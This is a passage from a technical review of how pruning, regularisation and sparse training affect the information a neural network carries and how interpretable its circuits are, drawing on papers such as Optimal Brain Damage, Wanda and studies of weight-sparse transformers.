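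Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, compared goals that use the decomposition with goals that use only ordinary mutual information. They trained networks of 100 neurons to store patterns, with the correct value of each neuron as a training target. Capacity is the number of patterns stored per neuron:

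| Training goal | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Classical Hopfield rule | 0.14 |
| Redundancy between the target and the other neurons' input | 1.59 |
| Information between the output and the target | 1.62 |
| Information between the output and both inputs together | 0.85 |
| Redundancy minus synergy | None |
| Information between the output and the other neurons' input | None |

Ordinary mutual information with the target worked as well as redundancy as a training goal, so good performance on this task does not require the decomposition. Blümel and colleagues argue that the two goals are equivalent until the memory is full, because until then a neuron can increase its information about the target only by increasing redundancy. The decomposition thus helps explain why the simpler goal works. Neurons that maximised information about their input without regard to the target stored nothing (last row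 of the table), which is also relevant to Kamimura's approach.

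## What information do pruning and regularisation remove?

Kamimura put information into a network before simplifying it because he expected the simplification to lose some. Most researchers who prune or regularise a network remove or shrink its weights, then check whether it still gives good answers. They don't measure information. Worse answers alone don't show what the network has lost, or whether it has lost any information.

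### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest and most widely used method, removes the weights closest to zero. A developer chooses a fraction of the weights to remove, such as 80%, and removes that fraction either from each layer separately or from the whole network using a single threshold. The developer then usually trains the remaining weights a little more, a step called fine-tuning.

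Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring each weight by how much the training error would rise without it. Deleting every weight in turn to find out would take too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the error. At the end of training the error is at a minimum and its slope is zero, so a small change in a weight w matters only through the curvature h, the rate at which the slope changes. Setting w to zero then raises the error by about

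score = h w² / 2

Optimal Brain Damage gives a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 a score of 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 a score of 0.125. It would therefore remove the second weight, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the first because it is smaller.

Le Cun and his colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable parameters. They could delete about 1,500 of them, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on training or test digits if they retrained the rest. Without retraining, their estimate of the error was accurate up to about 800 deletions.

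The estimate assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up. Suppose a neuron has to copy an input that it receives through two connections, each with a weight of 0.5, and the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Each weight has a curvature of 2, and the estimated increase in error from deleting it is 0.25. Deleting both should therefore increase the error by 0.5, but it actually increases it by 1. If only one is deleted, retraining can bring the error back to zero by raising the other weight to 1. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised this assumption and also warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary.

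Curvature is expensive to calculate for a language model. Wanda, the method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), uses the inputs instead:

score = |w| × √(sum of squared inputs to that weight)

Wanda scores each weight using a small sample of text. It compares only weights that feed the same neuron, removes those with the lowest scores and needs no retraining. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that some activations in large language models are consistently much larger than others, and that Wanda protects the weights that multiply them.

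Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If the error is half the squared change in a neuron's weighted sum, the curvature for a weight is the average of its squared input. The two weights above would then have typical inputs of 10 and 1, and over a sample of 100 inputs they score as follows:

| Method | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.5 | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
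| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Wanda | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Optimal Brain Damage estimates how removing a weight affects the network's final error, while Wanda estimates only how it affects the next neuron's sum.

Developers can also remove whole layers. Each transformer layer adds an update to the activations it receives, so removing a layer means leaving out its update. TALE, the method that *TAPIOCA* studies, tries removing each layer in turn, drops the one whose absence improves accuracy most, and repeats this until no removal helps.

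None of these scores measures information. An input that is always 10 carries zero bits, but Wanda gives its weight a high score. Keeping that weight can be the right decision, since the next neuron's output may depend on the constant.

### Penalties and noise during training

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the error for one weight is ½(w − a)², so that the best weight without a penalty is a. With penalties of ¼w² and ½|w|, the best weights are:

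| No penalty | Weight decay | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

An L1 penalty sets small weights to exactly zero, so it prunes the network during training, whereas weight decay only shrinks weights. Shrinking weights need not remove information. Halving all the weights into a noiseless linear layer halves its activations, and doubling the activations reverses this. A penalty can even prevent information loss. Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy tanh network stopped compressing when a penalty kept its neurons away from the limits of tanh.

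Dropout switches off neurons only during training, so it removes nothing directly from the finished network, but it affects where the network stores information. Suppose only one of two neurons carries a bit about the label, and training always switches off one of the two at random. The bit is then missing half the time. If both neurons carry the bit, it is always available, so dropout favours redundancy.

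*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) looked for this effect in networks trained on handwritten digits. Its method, ActSpec, finds subsets of neurons that are jointly relevant to a prediction. With more dropout, the relevant information moved into smaller subsets and became more redundant. These changes should make the network easier to prune, but they also make single-neuron ablations less informative.

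Gaussian dropout multiplies activations by random noise instead of switching neurons off. The noise makes I(X;T) finite, so *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) uses these networks to estimate it under different strengths of regularisation. The paper leaves the noise on while sampling activations. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so these estimates describe the network during training better than the network in use.

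### Penalising the bits in the weights

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, treated regularisation as a communication problem. A sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network, followed by corrections for its errors. A complicated network needs few corrections but takes many bits to describe. Training minimises the total:

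bits for the weights + bits for the errors

If the sender encodes every weight to the same fine precision with a code based on a fixed Gaussian, the first term is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, apart from a constant. That is ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp considered it wasteful, because many weights don't need to be precise. They gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q and charged for its divergence from a distribution P that sender and receiver had agreed on. If P has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cost follows the same formula as the penalty in the variational information bottleneck, but applies to a weight instead of an activation:

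| Mean of the weight | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.18 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

A weight adds no net bits to the message if it is pure noise from the agreed distribution. The sender must transmit an exact value drawn from Q, which takes more bits than the table shows. But the receiver can later work out which random bits the sender used for the draw, and these are subtracted from the total. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this idea to Wallace in 1990.

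Hinton and van Camp tried the method on 105 peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers, with a network of 521 weights. They replaced the single agreed Gaussian with a mixture of five that adapted during training. On 420 other molecules, the squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.967 without any penalty and 0.317 with the best weight decay. Limiting the information in the weights clearly helped, but the advantage over weight decay was small and came from one data set.

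The same experiment shows that such a penalty can remove too much. The network with the shortest total description had equal weights everywhere except the output bias, and it predicted no better than guessing the average. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment". They avoided that solution by starting with 5% of the penalty and raising it gradually. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) later extended the approach to most types of network and derived a simple pruning rule from it.

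The number of bits needed to describe a network's weights does not determine how many bits its activations carry about the input. A layer that copies its input needs only weights of 0 and 1, yet it preserves all the information in it. A layer with thousands of precisely tuned weights may feed a single on-off neuron, which carries at most 1 bit about the input.

### Three meanings of lost information

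Suppose one neuron in a network detects cats, and the output neuron for "cat" reads it. Someone prunes the network, and it stops recognising cats. "Lost information" could then mean any of the following:

- **Absent from the activations.** Pruning has cut the detector's inputs, so its activation is constant, and no other neuron distinguishes cats. No later layer and no probe can recover the label.
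- **Present but no longer read out.** Pruning has cut the connection from the detector to the output. A probe can still find cats in the activations, but the network doesn't use them.
- **Removed from the weights.** The remaining weights no longer contain what the network learned about cats, and it would need labelled examples to learn this again.

For a single neuron, one can state the loss from the activations exactly. *Shannon observables* (2025) notes that after someone fixes neuron i at zero, the later layers can have at most I(T₋ᵢ;Y) bits about the target, where T₋ᵢ is the rest of the layer. The drop from the full layer is therefore at least

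I(T;Y) − I(T₋ᵢ;Y) = I(Tᵢ;Y|T₋ᵢ)

This is zero for a neuron with an exact duplicate, but 1 bit for either neuron in an exclusive-or pair.

Mutual information is a very lenient test of a whole network, since a layer that still responds differently to every image passes even if the network's answers have become useless. A severely pruned network can still fail, because a layer that has lost all its inputs gives the same output for every image. For milder pruning, it is more informative to measure what a simple probe can still use.

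The weights hold information about the training data, not about the input image. This information doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of weights, because the choice of which weights to keep is also informative. There are about 2¹³⁴ ways to keep 38 weights out of 192, so the pattern of zeros could hold up to 134 bits. Le Cun and colleagues deleted 60% of their network's parameters and retrained the rest. The good result showed that a smaller network could do the task, but not that the deleted parameters had held no information, because retraining used the labels again.

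### When a few classes bear the damage

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) showed that pruning can do damage that average accuracy does not reflect. The pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the losses were in a small set of classes and atypical examples, especially rare and difficult cases. Later researchers treated this as an unavoidable result of having fewer weights. We cannot tell from the errors alone whether the classifiers had lost the relevant information or still had it but had stopped using it.

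In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) separated these possibilities for a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. He removed the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which scores each class on missed cases and false alarms and then averages the scores equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Performance dropped substantially on 17 classes.

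Biswas then trained a linear probe for each collapsed class on the activations just before the output. Each probe's score was the area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random example of the class above a random example from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.908, and the average was only 0.007 lower than for the dense model. A probe with a high score can still give many false alarms when the class is rare. But when Biswas trained a new last layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, macro-F1 rose to 0.526, close to its original level.

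So most of the class information was still in the activations, but the last layer no longer decoded it correctly. Pruning may have removed a small part of the information, since a network whose first layer Biswas had protected from pruning reached 0.548 with the same kind of new last layer.

The problem started in that first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them and cut off about 29 of the layer's 64 filters, the units that scan the traffic data. During fine-tuning, the network then stored wrong values for the averages it uses to normalise the activations of a few remaining filters. Recalculating these averages from unlabelled data, without changing any weights, reduced the loss in macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.039.

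This repair is stronger evidence about the weights than the new last layer is because, unlike training a new layer, it uses no labels. The remaining weights must already have contained most of what the detector needed to tell the classes apart, though they may have relearned some of it during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the pruned network scored only 0.008, and recalculating the averages did not help.

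The number of remaining weights poorly predicted the damage. The collapsed detector had 5,823 weights left and lost 0.271, while a different type of network had only 3,007 left and lost 0.022. Leaving the 192 first-layer weights alone and pruning the rest as before reduced the loss to 0.013. Some damage to particular classes therefore comes from how a developer distributes the pruning, though this result does not refute Hooker and colleagues, whose image networks had much larger first layers.

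What a network "needs" also depends on the question it is tested on. When the test was only whether traffic is an attack, the collapsed detector had a slightly higher F1 score than the original (0.972 compared with 0.969), even though it flagged 82% of harmless traffic.

### Answers that a language model can still reach

A language model normally writes an answer by choosing the most probable next token each time, which is called greedy decoding. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) took questions that pruned models answered wrongly with greedy decoding and retested them with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and with random sampling. Beam search alone raised scores by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the language. Many correct answers were therefore still among the likely outputs but no longer ranked first. A little help in the prompt also fixed some of the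 failures.

Sampling recovered 59% of the failed answers in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. More of the loss in those two languages may be genuine, though the weights may still contain answers that sampling didn't find. A recovered answer also doesn't mean that the model can answer reliably, because the recovery rates count an answer that appears anywhere among the candidates, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which candidate is right.

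A pruned model may also stop giving coherent answers. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) sorted responses into correct answers, coherent but wrong answers, and degenerate or missing ones. Degenerate or missing responses became more common as pruning increased, even when the text used to choose which weights to prune came from the same field as the test. Marking a garbled response as a wrong answer would suggest that the model had forgotten a fact, when it may have lost the ability to state any answer.

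*Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) compared the activations of attention heads in LLaMA-7B before and after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the weights. It identified the main directions in which the activations differed and added estimates of the missing components back to the pruned model, which restored much of its performance. The important damage was therefore concentrated in relatively few directions. However, the correction was derived using the unpruned model, so the result doesn't show that the pruned model still held all the information it needed.

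Losing information can be useful when it reduces memorisation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned attention heads from language models while checking that the models still predicted text well. The pruned models reproduced fewer passages from their training data word for word. Removing different sets of heads had this effect, which suggests that many heads contribute to memorisation. The test only checks whether a model can continue a passage, so it can't show whether a missing passage is gone from the weights or is still there but can no longer be retrieved.

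### Layers that help on one task and harm another

The effect of removing layers depends on the task. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cut off the later layers of a 32-layer language model and sent the remaining activations straight to the output stage. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model, the first 24 layers scored 0.94 at finding an item in the prompt, but only 0.47 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The later layers therefore matter more for the second kind of task. They may supply knowledge, or they may rearrange what earlier layers have computed into a form that the output stage can read. A probe trained on layer 24 would help distinguish these explanations.

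*TAPIOCA* found a similar dependence on the inputs. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model further on mathematics. It then solved 87.5% of the problems in MATH500, a test close to that training, and TALE could not remove any layer without lowering the score. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, removing layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. The paper describes this as the full MMLU test in its text but lists only the mathematics questions in its table.

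The trade-off was clearer in a small transformer that the researchers trained to predict the values of straight-line functions with coefficients between −1 and 1. Removing any layer made its predictions for these functions less accurate, and removing one particular layer increased the average squared error almost 1,500-fold. But when the coefficients ranged from −2 to 2, which was wider than the training range, removing that same layer reduced the error from 0.0405 to 0.0344.

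The estimated information about the answer rose in the layer after each removal, as the opening section described, so TALE may be removing layers that act as bottlenecks. The researchers reject this explanation because TALE also removed layers that had increased the estimate. If a method removes both kinds of layer, a layer's effect on the estimate can't explain which ones it removes. They also reject the idea that TALE works like regularisation, because it improved predictions for functions without noise. That argument is weaker, since regularisation can discourage complicated solutions even when the data are clean.

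Their own explanation is that, on unfamiliar inputs, some layers shift the distances between activations away from their pattern on familiar inputs, and later layers then respond badly. On one set of mathematics questions, the full model scored 36.0%, and removing layer 23 raised this to 37.8%. Keeping the layer but inserting a linear map that approximately reversed its effect gave 37.5%. Inserting a random rotation instead reduced the score almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

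The rotation result is stronger evidence, because the first improvement is only 1.5 points. A rotation is reversible, so it doesn't change the activations' mutual information with the answer, and a newly trained linear probe could extract just as much afterwards. The later layers failed because they were trained on activations in one particular arrangement. Mutual information alone therefore can't predict how well a pruned network will perform, even if the estimates are perfect.

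### Using information to decide what to prune

Information measures can still help to choose what to remove. In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) adapted Mattsson and colleagues' effective information for pruning without the training data. They fed Gaussian noise into a network, measured the mutual information across each connection, added up the values for each neuron and removed the neurons with the lowest totals. Across 24 small networks, the error generally rose less than with competing methods, particularly when they removed few neurons, but they described the gains as marginal. The method did worse in deeper networks and did badly on handwritten digits, whose mostly black pixels don't resemble Gaussian noise.

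Adding up separate values ignores redundancy, so the method can keep two neurons that carry the same information. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, instead judge each neuron by what it adds to the neurons they are keeping. If T is a layer, T′ the neurons that remain and N the original next layer, they aim for

I(T′;N) = I(T;N)

In a deterministic network with finite entropies, T determines N, so the right-hand side is H(N) and the equation implies that H(N|T′) is zero. Some function can therefore reconstruct the next layer from the remaining neurons. Westphal and colleagues take this as a guarantee that retraining can restore the network, and they report that their method consistently outperforms leading alternatives, whether they prune before or after training.

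However, the reconstruction may require more computation than one layer can perform. Suppose a layer contains two independent bits A and B, along with their exclusive-or C, and the next neuron takes only C as input. Removing C preserves all the information, because A and B determine it. But a single ReLU neuron cannot compute an exclusive-or from A and B, so retraining that neuron would not restore the output. Removing A or B instead would cause no damage. One could avoid the wrong choice by measuring the information that the next layer can use.

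In *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, Isik, Weissman and No (2022) study how to store a network in as few bits as possible. They use Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which relates the number of bits in a description to the error it causes. They measure that error by the change in the model's output, and conclude that any good compression method must include pruning, explicitly or implicitly.

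Using bits to describe small weights is wasteful when the same bits could describe larger ones more accurately, as a standard result for Gaussian numbers illustrates. Describing a number of variance v with an average squared error of D takes ½ log₂(v/D) bits, or none if v is no larger than D. Suppose two weights have variances of 1 and 0.01, and each may have an average squared error of 0.04. The first takes 2.32 bits. The second takes none, and the best description sets it to zero.

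This justifies some pruning, but not every pruned network. The result depends on how one measures the change in output. The average change can stay small while the network fails completely on a rare class, so a developer who cares about that class has to give it enough weight in the measure.

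## Is a pruned or sparse network easier to interpret?

Developers usually prune networks to save memory and computation. Some researchers hope that removing weights will also make a network easier to follow, because each connection lets one part influence another. In the digit classifier from the opening section, 784 pixels can reach each output neuron through 20 hidden neurons, which makes 15,680 routes. The number of routes multiplies with each added layer, and the effect of pruning compounds in the same way. Removing 90% of the weights at random from each of three successive layers leaves only about one route in a thousand.

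A network with fewer connections has fewer paths to trace, but the neurons along them may still respond to several unrelated things. Results so far are encouraging for networks trained with few weights and mostly disappointing for networks pruned after training.

### Language models trained with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction of weights they kept over the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

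One argument for sparsity starts from superposition, the hypothesis that an ordinary network packs the computations of a much larger, tidier network into too few neurons. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons and single channels through which layers read and write, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on-off switch and minimises

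task error + penalty × number of nodes kept

Nodes that are off stay at their average activation. The standard target was a log loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for their tasks.

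Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges. If five neurons in a dense model all take input from the same ten channels, they have 50 edges, while five neurons in a sparse model might have ten. A reader has to explain each edge, so having fewer is an advantage, but the ratio does not show that sparse circuits use fewer neurons.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

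The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

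Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and they chose tasks that looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

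They also tried a more conventional regulariser, a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. Strong penalties often set every weight to zero. Even after they added a limit to prevent this, the models predicted slightly worse at every level of sparsity than models that kept only the largest weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role of their own, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70m.

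### Does the circuit describe the model?

A small circuit can do a task differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) draws on this work to explain two ways a search for circuits can go wrong. First, transformers rescale their activations at every layer. When an experimenter freezes most nodes at their averages, the activations vary less, and the rescaling amplifies the remaining variation. A few nodes can then stand in for many. Second, a search that rewards correct answers can find rules the model does not use. Zhang tested this by searching an image classifier for circuits that label pictures of one class as another, unrelated class. The classifier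 itself does not do this, but the search found circuits that did it with 92.9% accuracy on new pictures, using 19% of the nodes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from other, randomly chosen text. In early trials, this test was much harder to pass than one that replaces nodes with an average. The prediction about long lists held in the complete model, which is some reassurance about the bracket circuit, but the other circuits need tests of the same kind.

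### A vision transformer pruned after training

Zhang asked whether pruning brings similar benefits to DeiT-III, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The main experiments used the pruning method Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the remaining ones for two more passes through the data. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed, and to 61.5% with 90% removed.

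The extra training can change a network by itself, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control. One measure was how well the neurons most relevant to a class separated pictures of that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the control and 0.791 after 70% pruning. So the extra training made the neurons less selective, and pruning seems to have reversed a little of that loss.

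To measure whether the weights form modules, Zhang divided the neurons in each block into 12 groups and calculated

cut = Σ (weight of connections that leave the group / total weight of the group's connections)

A low cut means the groups are well separated. Sparse networks are easier to separate by chance, so the "modularity gap" subtracts the real network's cut from the average cut of copies with shuffled weights. The gap doubled at 70% pruning and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase at 70% came from the pattern of missing weights. When the shuffled copies kept that pattern, the gap was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

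A network with modular weights may still use the same modules for every class. For example, if one module detects shapes and another detects colours, every class may need both. Zhang therefore looked for a circuit for each of 100 classes. A circuit here is a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's own decisions about whether a picture belongs to the class. A limit on rescaling prevented the amplification described above.

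A circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to make more mistakes, so the comparison has to hold accuracy constant. Zhang compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured as

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if a network chooses "alligator" for 10% of pictures, a circuit that never chooses it agrees with the network 90% of the time, but its κ is zero. For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any of the networks' circuits had reached and trimmed the others until they only just reached it. These were the results for networks that had their extra training on labelled pictures:

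| Network | Modularity gap | Nodes in a class circuit | Circuit's share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Zhang also tried retraining pruned networks to imitate the original network's outputs. In all four combinations, the circuits were larger than the original's by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of the network's 74,160 nodes, or roughly 400 to 600 nodes on top of about 11,000. In a separate comparison, the unpruned control's circuits grew by 0.24 points, and the 70% pruned network's circuits grew by a further 0.58.

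The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Pruning also did not reduce the overlap between circuits for different classes.

The evidence that pruning didn't simplify the circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them. Without the limit on rescaling, the estimate pointed to smaller circuits after pruning, but it was too uncertain to show a real reduction. When Zhang replaced ablated nodes with their values for other pictures instead of averages, the 70% pruned network still had larger circuits, but the 90% pruned network showed no clear difference. Even the original network's circuits have thousands of nodes each, far too many for anyone to read them the way they can read the string-closing circuit.

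### Restoring the missing weights

Zhang also tested whether the class circuits contained what each class depends on. The test had four steps:

1. Find the circuit for a class in the original network.
2. Prune 70% of the weights without any retraining, so that all the damage comes from the missing weights.
3. Put back some of the pruned weights between the circuit's nodes, at their original values, and leave everything else pruned.
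4. Measure how much of the fall in the class's average log-probability this reverses.

The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the network's main layers, but they reversed 93% of the total damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, between random nodes, or from outside the circuit with similar pruning scores reversed at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on the American alligator, the class with the largest drop, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights returned it to 92%.

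Choosing weights by their importance to the class, without using a circuit, reversed at most 65% of the damage from Wanda and 66% of the damage from magnitude pruning. The circuits therefore identify a set of connections that the class relies on and that a ranking of individual weights partly misses. This makes circuit size a more credible measure of how decisions work. But Zhang tested only circuits from the original network, and the size comparison also depends on circuits from pruned and retrained networks.

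Classes with larger original circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% pruning, with rank correlations of 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning. In Zhang's tests, circuit size improved predictions for unseen classes only with magnitude pruning.

### Heatmaps and concepts

Two studies from 2025 found that light pruning can improve the explanations people draw from image classifiers. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 image classifier on pictures from ten classes. They removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed.

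Light pruning made the heatmaps more concentrated. Those based on simple gradients were sharpest at about 10% pruning, and those from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, at about 20%. The researchers also grouped similar patterns of activation to find the visual concepts behind the class "parachute". In the original network, the main concepts were bright canopies against the sky, and these remained at 10% to 20% pruning. From 30%, the groups began to mix canopies with water and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, even though accuracy had hardly changed. The concept analysis covers only one class, and the researchers interpreted the pictures themselves.

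Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a heatmap fell inside the outline of the object. They found "sweet spots", where both this score and accuracy improved, at 15% pruning for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50, but none for the transformer ViT-B-32. In the two ResNets, the score held steady or rose even at pruning levels where accuracy fell. A heatmap that stays on the object may look better without describing the decision more accurately, as with the bounding boxes in an earlier section.

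Suwal and colleagues also ran deletion tests. Pruned networks usually lost accuracy faster as the highest-scoring pixels disappeared, which they interpreted as more faithful heatmaps. Zhang's results suggest another explanation. Zhang removed pixels from DeiT-III's pictures in the order of a heatmap and in random order, and calculated the average probability that remained for the predicted class:

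| Network | Heatmap order | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Unpruned control | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The 90% pruned network loses confidence whichever pixels are removed, so its heatmaps are barely better than chance, even though they score best in the first column. Suwal and colleagues compared pruned networks with the original network, not with a baseline of randomly removed pixels, so some of the improvement they found may come from the same fragility.

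### Why sparse training may differ from pruning

Zhang suggests that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation already organised for a dense network. Both Zhang and Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights, so the selection rule can't explain the difference. But Gao and colleagues applied the rule at every training step, so the set of surviving weights could change as the model learned. Zhang's networks kept a fixed set of weights after pruning and had two training passes to recover.

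Sparse training can also give a model more neurons. In Kamimura's example, one neuron responds to both cats and cars. Pruning can cut the neuron's link to cats or to cars, but it can't add a second neuron so that each has its own. With sparse training, Gao and colleagues could widen their models without adding nonzero weights.

An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports, describes how superposition creates "interference weights", which are connections between concepts that arise only because the concepts share the same limited space. These weights can be large even when they are useless or harmful, in which case removing small weights would leave them in place. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind the sparse language models argues that sparse weights are a straightforward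 way to rule out such interference, but regards the need to train a new model as a drawback.

Starting from a dense model may still work if one creates new units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Suppose ten inputs feed ten outputs and all 100 weights are 1. A single unit that adds up the inputs and sends the total to every output produces the same results with 20 weights. Pruning the original matrix to 20 weights would leave each output with an average of two of its ten inputs.

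Yan and colleagues compared their method with others that train a replacement for part of the model. At equal prediction error, their circuits generally needed fewer connections and units, and their method used less than 1% as much data. They tested it on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion weights, mostly by replacing one matrix at a time. Exact factorisations with dense factors did not give the same advantage, so the sparse connections seem to matter.

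None of these studies isolates the effect of sparse training. The successful ones used language models and counted edges, while Zhang used image classifiers and counted nodes. Training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start, as Zhang proposes, would test that effect directly.

### Which network does the explanation describe?

Calculating an information measure from a network's activations does not change its weights, so the measure describes the original network. Ablation changes the network only during a test. Pruning and retraining, however, produce a different network, and an explanation of it may be wrong for the original.

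Pruning DeiT-III by 70% and retraining it lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, but changed the network's first choice on about 12% of pictures. For those pictures, an explanation of the pruned network's answer can't explain the original's. Where the two networks agree, Kamimura's objection to student networks applies to pruned ones too.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense networks by training a sparse model alongside maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model, and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The evidence is only preliminary, but this method tests the explanation on the dense model, which is the one people want to understand.

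The main approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What it changes | What it needs | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning after training | Removes weights; retraining alters the rest | A trained network and usually more training | Which parts a task can do without | The new network may work differently and be no simpler |
| Training with sparse weights | The whole network, from the start | Far more computation for the same ability | Circuits small enough to trace by hand | The model is weak, or the circuit does not match its computation |
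| Regularisation | What the network learns | A training run and a choice of penalty | How much complexity a task requires | Small weights may still matter, and strong penalties remove useful ones |
| Information measures | Nothing | Activations for many inputs and a good estimator | What a neuron or layer carries about a chosen variable | Estimates are biased, or the network does not use the information |

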